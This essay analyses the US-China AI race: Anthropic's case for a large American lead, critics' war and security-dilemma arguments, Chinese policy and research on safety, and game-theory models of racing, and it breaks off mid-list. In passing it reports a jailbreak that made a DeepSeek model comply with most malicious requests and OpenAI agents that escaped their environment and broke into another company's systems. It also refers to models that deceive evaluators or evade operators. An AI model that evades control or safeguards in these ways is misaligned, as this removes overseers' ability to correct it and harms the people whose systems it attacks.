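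4. The United States can extend its lead to between 12 and 24 months by keeping advanced chips and the outputs of American models away from Chinese developers.
5. A close race pushes companies to release models too early and makes governments reluctant to regulate. A large lead takes away much of that pressure.
6. American companies and officials would use the extra time to make AI safer.

By this argument, America should extend its lead and then use some of it to slow down. Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to discuss safety if America is well ahead.

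Amodei supports the first premise in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by asking readers to imagine a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. It could put ten million of them to work on military strategy, ten million on drones and ten million on intelligence. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

The second premise is that AI could remove a limit on dictators. They have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and people sometimes refuse. Anthropic, which makes this argument, cites the facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data in Xinjiang as an early example. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of last year, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly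 malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

For the last premise, Amodei relies on regulation rather than the companies' goodwill. His June essay calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block releases that pose unacceptable risks. He limits both to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. He also proposes that democracies form a coalition to share chips, deny them to adversaries and coordinate safety rules. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

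Simple arithmetic shows how much time a lead could buy. Suppose China needs 18 months to match today's best American models, and both countries would otherwise move equally fast. If American companies then drop to half speed, China draws level after *t* months, where

*t* = 18 + *t*/2, so *t* = 36.

If the United States developed AI at half speed while China kept its pace, an 18-month lead would last three years and a six-month lead would last one. This calculation ignores any slowdown in China from having fewer new American models to copy. The United States can use up its lead only once, so it matters whether it slows down at the stage when safety work helps most.

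Anthropic's scenarios suggest that today's American lead is too short. In the bad scenario, set in 2028, Chinese models are "only a few months behind", which the company calls neck and neck. It estimates the current lead at "at least several months", so by that standard the pressure to cut corners already exists.

### How large is the lead?

The answer depends heavily on what one measures.

| Measure | Estimate | Source |
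|---|---|---|
| Scores of the best models | The best American model is 2.7% ahead | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
| Time | At least several months | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Size of data centres | Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Compute owned | Just over 5% of the world total for all Chinese companies, over 70% for five American ones | Epoch AI, end of 2025 |
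| Chip production | Huawei's output in 2026 is 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027 | An analysis cited by Anthropic |

The two countries are almost level on the first measure. If the 2.7% refers to a chess-style rating of about 1,500, like those on leaderboards where users pick the better of two answers, the gap is 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

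But two models that answer everyday questions almost equally well can differ greatly in the abilities that worry governments, such as hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared China's position to sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun.

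For considering a possible slowdown, it is more useful to measure the American lead in time, though the estimates are rough. A critic of AI 2040's Plan A put the lead at about eight months this summer. That is compatible with Anthropic's figure but well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants.

Epoch AI compared Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but it is held back because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

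China can stay within months of the United States with so little compute partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. A developer that knows an approach works can skip many of the failed experiments. It can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models.

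The compute figures also leave out smuggled and rented chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. Extra compute also brings diminishing returns, so ten times as many chips do not make a model ten times as good.

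These measures matter for different arguments. If the goal is for the world to run on American AI, total compute matters because every customer's request uses some. Quality may matter less than price. Anthropic worries that Huawei and Alibaba could fill data centres in poorer countries with cheap models that are slightly behind but good enough, so China might win many customers without catching up.

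If the goal is to gain time for safety, the lead that matters is the one measured in months, and more compute helps only if it lengthens that lead. Anthropic thinks it can, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and because the country with more chips will also have more researchers as AI takes over research. On this view, the chip gap is an early sign of a gap in models that has not yet appeared.

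That may be right, but the United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and four years later the lead in models is still only months. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and wants the government to stop all three. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers rented chips, so it will test the fourth premise. If the rule works and the lead is still about eight months at the end of 2027, the controls probably can't produce the lead Anthropic wants. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stricter controls and laws against distillation, because they would handicap its competitors.

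### Could the race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race imply that it is disastrous. They too assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage over every other military, and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

If America were about to build a superintelligence, China's leaders would see it as a threat to their country's existence, because it might disable their nuclear weapons. They could respond by stealing the model, and if they succeeded, America would lose its lead. If American security prevented the theft, they would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, in the hope of keeping the war limited.

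Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war:

- China does not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing, and America has no need to hurry.
- America keeps the project secret. This is unlikely to work for something that needs enormous data centres and power supplies.
- China believes it can win. But then the race is close, and America has no spare time for safety.

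The last case is the most damaging for Anthropic's argument, because a lead large enough to leave time for safety work may also make the trailing country desperate.

They also argue that a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, because rivals would keep up with gradual progress or have time to interfere. But AI is hardest to control when progress is fast, since researchers have little time to find out whether their methods still work on each new system. And if America did control its superintelligence, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

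The argument about war depends on governments seeing the danger as clearly as Katzke and Futerman do. But Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computer research. They think the risk of war would rise if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

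Anthropic could also reply that it expects a long contest rather than a decisive victory. But Amodei's comparison of marines with swordsmen implies something very close to a decisive advantage. If a three-year lead is worth that much, China has good reason to fear it, and if it isn't, losing the race would be less terrible than Amodei suggests.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage is less likely than racers assume. AI probably improves through many small steps, and being one step ahead would not be enough to dominate a rival. A country might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and its rivals can prevent that by distilling its models, sabotaging its data centres or stealing its weights. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, whose top level would keep out the most capable governments.

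They also challenge the idea that fast progress helps safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a model has become too dangerous, and these are of little use to a developer that cannot stop when its model fails one.

The second of these points is an argument for having some slack, and Anthropic would agree with it. The two sides disagree about whether the slack should come from being far ahead or from an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many of the dangers would remain even if engineers solved alignment. Laws and treaties take time, and a race leaves less time for them.

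The hardest case for all of these critics is a China that races whatever America does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds one if America holds back. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman admit that a government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. They answer that the 20% isn't fixed, and that an agreement both sides could check might push it below 10%.

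Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. In 2025 they argued that no true race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier models and many developers were still publishing their weights. Some of that evidence has since weakened, as Anthropic reports that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. But Rendall and colleagues concluded this autumn that China was not visibly trying to reach superintelligence first, a claim that depends on how one interprets the Chinese government's aims.

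### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call it a security dilemma when the steps one country takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Suppose two neighbours distrust each other, and one buys a guard dog. The other sees a dangerous animal by the fence and buys a bigger dog. Both are now less safe, though neither wanted to attack.

The chip controls have a stated military purpose, but Beijing can easily see them as an attempt to keep the whole country behind permanently. Some American statements make that reading hard to avoid. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He probably meant to reassure democracies, but a Chinese general could fairly read this as a plan to end his government.

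AI makes the dilemma worse than it was with missiles. Satellites can count launchers, but they can't show whether the chips in a data centre are being used to serve customers or to plan a cyberattack. Rendall and colleagues expect each government to reach its own conclusions about who is ahead, which makes it easier for both to overrate their chances in a war. They also fear that frightened governments would let AI make military decisions to react faster. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes many of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

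Some American precautions, such as guarding model weights against theft, don't threaten China much, but a promise of military superiority does. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the chip controls but thinks that such an aggressive framing makes a good outcome less likely. He adds that the United States is presumably the country most likely to impose its will on others through AI.

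Rendall and colleagues suggest a use for the lead that would make America look less threatening. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. America was safer if Soviet weapons had good locks. Similarly, American companies could publish what they learn about alignment, because nobody benefits if China loses control of a superintelligence. But some alignment methods also make models more useful, and a company may not want to give those away.

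### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

Mythos Preview is probably the best example so far. Anthropic could have sold it to everyone in April 2026, but first gave it to selected partners so that they could repair their software. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This was possible because no competitor had released an equally capable model. If a Chinese company had put one online a week later, attackers would have had it before many of the repairs were finished.

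However, Anthropic only delayed a release and kept building stronger models. That gives up much less of a lead than its argument requires. Delaying a release would also do nothing about a model like Agent-4 in AI 2027.

This year OpenAI went further and paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios reported. But by then an actual break-in had made the danger clear. OpenAI also had close American rivals at the time, which suggests that a company without a comfortable lead can sometimes pause if it is alarmed enough.

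An earlier case is less encouraging. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on superintelligence alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 and reportedly never delivered the computing power. Competition from China can hardly explain that, since OpenAI was probably ahead of all its competitors in 2023 and had time to spare.

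A lead over China does not protect a company from an American rival six weeks behind it, so the companies would need a law, or an agreement like the pacing Amodei proposed in September, before they could all use the lead to slow down. Anthropic's version of the argument depends on Washington regulating once America is safely ahead, but the people who treat winning as the goal see regulation as a way to lose the race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about alignment to give up part of the lead for it.

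Better evidence would come from tracking how companies behave as the lead changes. If the November chip rule works, the gap with China should grow during 2027. If Anthropic's argument is right, American developers would then test their models for longer before using them, even internally, and devote a larger share of their compute to safety. If they keep the same schedule, or if their delays depend only on how close the nearest American rival is, a lead over China does not by itself improve safety.

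Companies could also commit in advance to slowing down. In its essay, Anthropic asks the government for tighter controls now, but it doesn't specify how much of their 12-to-24-month lead American developers would give up, or which warning signs would prompt them to. A published rule, such as six months at half speed if a model deceives its evaluators, would let outsiders check whether companies follow it.

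## How China's government and researchers see the race

People who argue for keeping the American lead assume that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. That depends on what China is trying to build. If its leaders want to build superintelligence first, an American slowdown gives them a chance to overtake. If they mainly want more productive factories and hospitals, China is still a competitor, but perhaps not in building superintelligence, which is what Washington fears most.

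### What Chinese policy aims at

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee on 16 April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. They see AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve many industries at once. Their main national programme, AI Plus, puts AI into manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services.

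Chan describes several other races that matter more in China than the one to AGI. Chinese developers compete to build models that need less computing power, to win users for them worldwide, and to put AI into machines. Unitree built over 5,000 humanoid robots last year, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

This is partly out of necessity, because China has much less money and fewer chips to compete with. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. If scarcity explains China's choice to compete at something else, that choice could change when the scarcity ends, so Chan's evidence is a less reliable guide to 2030 than to the present.

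Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai makes a similar argument in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. Lu notes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. The United States concentrates resources on a few companies in the hope of a breakthrough, whereas China builds networks of computing power and opens up industries so that AI spreads through the economy. Lu still describes China's approach as a path towards AGI, but admits that nobody can predict when it would produce a breakthrough.

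### The evidence that China is racing

Some Chinese developers have more ambitious goals than those in their government's documents. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving AGI, as Chan acknowledges. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, as saying that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. Yao added that China would first have to make progress in advanced chips and put more resources into basic research.

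The government also wants to lead. Its 2017 plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. In April 2025 Xi Jinping held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) records that he stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI and improving Chinese chips and software. He also told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

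Chan compares the state's chip programme to the Manhattan Project. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, where Nvidia had 90% or more of the market before 2023. Production of Huawei's latest chip should reach 750,000 units this year, and Chinese chip manufacturers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two.

More chips would help China whether or not it wanted superintelligence, because the same data centre can serve hospitals or train a frontier model. Official plans are also weak evidence of what companies will do. America's AI Action Plan is largely about power lines, exports and jobs, yet American companies are working towards superintelligence. Alibaba or DeepSeek could do the same even if China's government cares mostly about robots.

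On this evidence, China is trying hard to keep up with the best American models and to lead in using AI. There is little sign that its leaders have decided to build a superintelligence first, but their plans would not stop a Chinese company from trying.

### Xi on "loss of control"

Xi's public remarks on the dangers of AI became sharper in July 2026. On 8 July he told a meeting of scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it is going wrong. But his general message to the scientists was that innovation should serve practical applications, according to People's Daily's *Scientists vow quicker path to applications* (2026).

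Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says she believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January, he had applied the idea to future technologies in general.

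It is hard to say what Xi meant by "loss of control". Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Arcesati thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks, which may mean flaws in the models themselves, from "secondary" ones. But an essay published the day before in the Party's leading theory journal focused more on preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misalignment as Western researchers understand it.

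Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum, notes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of a speech, while Xi gave the warning a prominent place. Lu thinks this changed because the danger seemed remote when Chinese models lagged far behind, and seems closer now that they are approaching the frontier.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that since 2017 Chinese policy has alternated between growth and control, depending on how strong China's leaders think their technology and economy are. If so, a larger American lead might make Beijing less interested in safety. Anthropic instead expects China to be more willing to discuss safety if the United States is well ahead.

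Xi gave no sign in his speech of wanting to slow AI development. He wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability", praised open-source models and offered developing countries 5,000 training places. He also objected to "placing one country's security over that of others", presumably a reference to American chip controls.

### The answer to calls for a slowdown

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had already set out the ministry's general position on 5 June, saying that AI does not belong exclusively to major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

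Dario Amodei published his proposal for pacing on 12 September. He wanted China to join a global slowdown, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips, and he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". On 14 September, a ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

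Guo called for everyone to work together and did not say whether China would slow down. The day before, the state-run *Global Times* had rejected Amodei's essay outright, calling it a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. State media can be blunter than diplomats, so an editorial like this shows what the government is happy for people to read, but it doesn't commit the government to refusing a deal.

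The suspicion has some basis in arithmetic. If Chinese developers need eight months to match what American ones can do now, and both countries agree to work at half speed, China would need 16 months. The gap in ability would stay the same but last twice as long, and the chip controls could widen it in the meantime.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with safety while denying China computing power.

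A slowdown could still suit China. If AI speeds up research much more in the leading country, the follower falls further behind every month that the race continues. In the AI 2027 scenario, China seeks a treaty for this reason. Beijing has publicly objected mainly to the terms Americans have offered, and nobody outside its government knows whether it would accept better ones.

### What Chinese researchers say

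Chinese academics share some of the government's suspicions but are more specific. After Anthropic raised the idea of an industry-wide pause in June, Yao Xu and four colleagues examined its motives in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing three days before raising the idea, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The figures it published to show that AI research was accelerating also showed investors how good its models were. A pause would raise the barriers for new competitors, and Anthropic had made no clear promise to slow its own work to the same extent.

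The Fudan analysts also doubt that a company so close to American intelligence can lead an international effort. They cite a report that six Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They also point out that Anthropic's two red lines for military customers, which forbid mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mostly protect people in the United States.

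These are good reasons for a foreign government to be wary of Anthropic, but they don't show that its warning is wrong. On the warning itself, the Fudan analysts rely mainly on Western sceptics such as Yann LeCun. They also argue that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities, and presumably they include China.

Several contributors to the Tsinghua collection are more hopeful. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the university's security centre, calls AI safety one of the few areas where the two countries can still cooperate. The centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings since 2019. Xiao worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and wants better communication about major incidents and joint discussion of safety tests. Sun Chenghao, a colleague, lists loss of control over advanced AI among the risks that neither country can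 handle alone, but Sun and Xiao do not propose a slowdown.

Qi Haotian, who writes about military AI in the same collection, is gloomier. He thinks the two countries could "win the race but lose security", because neither will risk looking weak. He considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because each side also hopes the new technology will change the balance in its favour.

Other Chinese researchers work directly with Western ones on extreme risks. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, who both signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, met Yoshua Bengio and others in London in April 2026. In a joint declaration, they warned that groups with little technical skill could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society"). That month,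 two more leading Chinese academics, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, joined a panel on existential risk hosted by US Senator Bernie Sanders, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026).

Chinese institutions also study superintelligence. In July, Fudan University released *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), on changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence. Its advisers included a member of the institute that develops China's electronics standards.

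Concordia AI, a research group that publishes an annual report on AI safety in China, found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Their focus has moved from what AI systems say to what AI agents do. A column in Jewish World Review concludes from this that Chinese officials are already convinced the risks are serious, but still need convincing that safety isn't a way to hold China back. The growth in papers is only weak evidence that officials take the risks seriously, since researchers can worry about a risk long before officials do.

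### How Chinese readers met AI 2027

AI 2027 portrays China as stealing American technology, and in one of its endings a coup replaces the Chinese government. It still seems to be freely accessible in mainland China. AI Frontiers studied 61 Chinese items about four Western essays, including AI 2027 and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Those two attracted the most coverage, with over 20 articles each and probably more than a million readers.

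The coverage was mostly serious, and 85% of the items took no position on the essay they described. But 57% never mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Coverage of AI 2027 was franker than most, but 40% of the items still left the competition out, as did 82% of those about Amodei's essay.

AI Era, a popular account on the messaging service WeChat, published a shortened AI 2027 timeline without any of the events that involve China. Its readers would learn that AI might escape human control in 2027 but not that the scenario includes a Chinese rival, so they would miss the scenario's main point about racing.

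Authors and editors probably made most of these cuts themselves, since the originals are available and some Chinese writers did discuss the race. AI Frontiers cites an earlier post on the forum LessWrong that attributed the gaps in the first coverage to self-censorship. Some editors may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. Threads on AI 2027 drew nearly 200,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where readers who knew the original complained that it was biased against China.

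AI Frontiers takes all this as a sign that the Chinese state has no settled position on transformative AI, which leaves room for foreign ideas. That seems plausible, but the readers were mostly people interested in technology, and a neutral summary doesn't show that its author, let alone an official, accepts the argument.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the two countries can begin to cooperate without trust or a treaty. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because this protects its own people.

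One purpose of talks between the United States and China would be to exchange methods, such as tests for whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators. Some of these methods could also help a rival build better models, so Sheehan would share only those that mostly improve safety. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. China could explain how it registers and tests models before release, since it has regulated AI in more detail than any other country.

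The second purpose is for each side to see what the other is doing. Otherwise, each will assume the other has abandoned safety to win. An American official can't verify a Chinese official's promise in conversation, but can often tell whether the Chinese side has thought hard about a risk.

Sheehan opposes letting China trade safety measures for chips, because he thinks a government that adopts such measures only as a concession will carry them out badly. His plan also makes Lee's question easier to answer, because Washington isn't asking Beijing to give anything up, so the two can share tests while the chip controls remain.

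Supporters of a joint slowdown could object that none of this matters while both countries keep racing. That is too strong, as a simple example shows. Suppose each country's AI has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that harms both countries. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

One country can make both safer without any agreement. If it cuts its own risk by a quarter, to 7.5%, the total risk falls to about 16.8%, or to 14.4% if the other country does the same.

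The example assumes that the safety measure has no drawbacks. If it instead required a six-month halt, a country eight months ahead would have to give up most of its lead to lower the total risk by about two percentage points. Many governments would refuse, particularly if they thought a rival's victory would be almost as bad as the disaster.

Safety in parallel therefore works best for measures that take little time, such as better tests, tighter security and closer monitoring of agents. It helps much less with a decision like the one over Agent-4 in AI 2027. If making superintelligence safe takes years of extra work, as Daniel Kokotajlo believes, each country will need some assurance that the other is waiting too. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

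The two ideas can also be stages of the same effort. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that American and Chinese officials discuss pacing at their September talks, but suggested that they first define urgent safety concerns and share research. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), published that month, Gewirtz and Sheehan judged that neither country was ready to slow down, though the two countries had plenty to discuss. Two governments that have never compared safety tests would find it very hard to agree on which results should trigger a pause.

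### What would show that China had changed course

The clearest sign of a Chinese race to superintelligence would be the state directing most of the country's advanced chips to one or two developers that used them mainly to automate AI research. It would then be hard to maintain that China only wants useful applications. At present the state spreads AI across many industries and leaves several companies to compete over models. AI 2027 depicts a hypothetical consolidation of this kind. A new official plan that named AGI or superintelligence as a national goal would also be important evidence, though a government could pursue either without announcing it.

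Secrecy about models is harder to interpret. Tech Policy Press reported in July that China was moving towards requiring developers to keep their most capable models closed and restrict them to approved users, though Xi was still promoting open source that month. A government might restrict models to win a race, but it might also want to keep dangerous tools from criminals or stop foreigners from copying Chinese work. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China adds in the DigiChina forum that companies have their own reason to close models, because frontier models are expensive and closed ones earn more money.

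China would give stronger evidence of a turn towards caution if its regulators delayed a leading Chinese model because of a dangerous test result, or if Beijing offered to discuss limits on frontier training without first demanding an end to the chip controls. Speeches about human control and new committees are weak evidence because they require China to give up very little.

Beijing's handling of a Chinese model as good as Mythos would be an early test of its priorities. Such a model could find serious weaknesses in software all over the world, including China's. If Beijing let the developer publish the weights as usual, it would seem to care more about spreading Chinese AI than about the danger. If it held the model back until Chinese and foreign companies had repaired their systems, that would be better evidence of concern for safety than anything Xi said in July. Keeping the model for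 the army and the security services would suggest that the race had become more important to Beijing than either safety or spreading Chinese AI.

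## What game theory says about rivals cutting safety

People who think neither country can risk slowing down often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. If the AI race works this way, promises to be careful are nearly worthless, because each rival gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

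The race could also be a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a rabbit if the other won't, so a promise to cooperate can hold if each believes the other. If the race is a stag hunt, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would mostly require each side to reassure the other that it will comply, rather than the penalties needed in a prisoner's dilemma.

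### A worked example

Suppose two rival companies or countries each choose to be Careful or Fast. Each values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by the other at *w*, and a disaster at 0. If *w* is 0, losing is as bad as a disaster, and if *w* is 1, a rival doesn't mind who wins.

The risk of disaster is 10% if both rivals are careful, 40% if one is fast and 50% if both are fast. Rivals that make the same choice have equal chances of winning, but a lone fast rival wins 90% of the time. A rival's payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average value of the outcome, where winning is worth 1 and losing is worth *w*. If both are careful, for example, each gets 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*w*).

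| Situation | Payoff | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.45 + 0.45*w* | 0.495 | 0.675 | 0.810 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 0.54 + 0.06*w* | 0.546 | 0.570 | 0.588 |
| Careful against a fast rival | 0.06 + 0.54*w* | 0.114 | 0.330 | 0.492 |
| Both fast | 0.25 + 0.25*w* | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0.450 |

Against a careful rival, going fast is the better choice if 0.54 + 0.06*w* is more than 0.45 + 0.45*w*, which holds when *w* is below about 0.23. Against a fast rival, going fast is the better choice when *w* is below about 0.66. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *w* is below about 0.23, because both rivals go fast although both would do better if both were careful.

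When *w* is between 0.23 and 0.66, the game is a stag hunt, and each rival wants to do whatever the other does. At *w* = 0.5, a rival should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the other will be, but at *w* = 0.3 it needs to be at least 79% sure.

Above 0.66, a rival minds losing so little that being careful is always its best choice. It would rather let a reckless competitor win than make a disaster more likely by being reckless too.

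The two rivals may have different values of *w*. Suppose one has a *w* of 0.1 and the other 0.5. The first goes fast whatever the second does, and the second, seeing this, goes fast too. So one government with the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma is enough to start a race, even if the other would gladly have stayed careful.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, rivals may avoid a race if they can watch each other. At *w* = 0.1, a rival that goes fast while the other stays careful raises its payoff from 0.495 to 0.546, but it gets only 0.275 if the other notices early enough to speed up too. Once the chance of being noticed in time is above about 19%, going fast lowers its expected payoff.

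### What separates the two games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reduce the question to one inequality. The first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to its normal pace while the other accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

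(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone. If winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and the slower country wins 10% of the time, the gain is 0.4 × 80 = 32, so a promise to go slowly can hold only if both countries put the added danger above 32.

This result depends on the assumption that one country's acceleration creates all of the danger and a second country's adds none. Once its rival has accelerated, a country can do the same without adding to the danger, so caution is never its best reply, however little it minds losing.

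Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until someone builds AGI, with both earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. The countries can then sustain a slow pace if each threatens to accelerate for good when the other cheats. The threat works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and steady development earns more in the meantime than racing does. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain to punish cheating. A deal is therefore easiest to keep while AGI still looks distant, which is probably when governments see the least need for one. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds dangers that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

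*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. If both sides pause, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds alone either wins or causes a disaster. If the other side has paused, building alone is a mistake once the chance of disaster is above

*W* / (*W* + *D*),

where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad a disaster is, both compared with nobody building anything. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt at a 10% chance of disaster. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough.

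How bad it would be to lose does not affect this threshold, because a rival that has stopped cannot win. It matters a great deal in the Careful-or-Fast example, where even a careful rival keeps building and may win. This is an argument for stopping over racing carefully, since a government that would never accept a 50% chance of losing a careful race might accept a halt in which nobody wins.

The argument holds only if the halt is complete and leaders are fairly content with the world as it is. A commenter on the post points out that a leader might expect superintelligence to let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. That leader would put *W* very high, and would agree to stop only if the risk of disaster were much larger.

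Katzke and Futerman also reject the prisoner's dilemma, and call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Most later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, who asked how much safety each team gives up when several race to build the first powerful AI. Their model has these parts:

- There are *n* teams, each with a capability that chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*.
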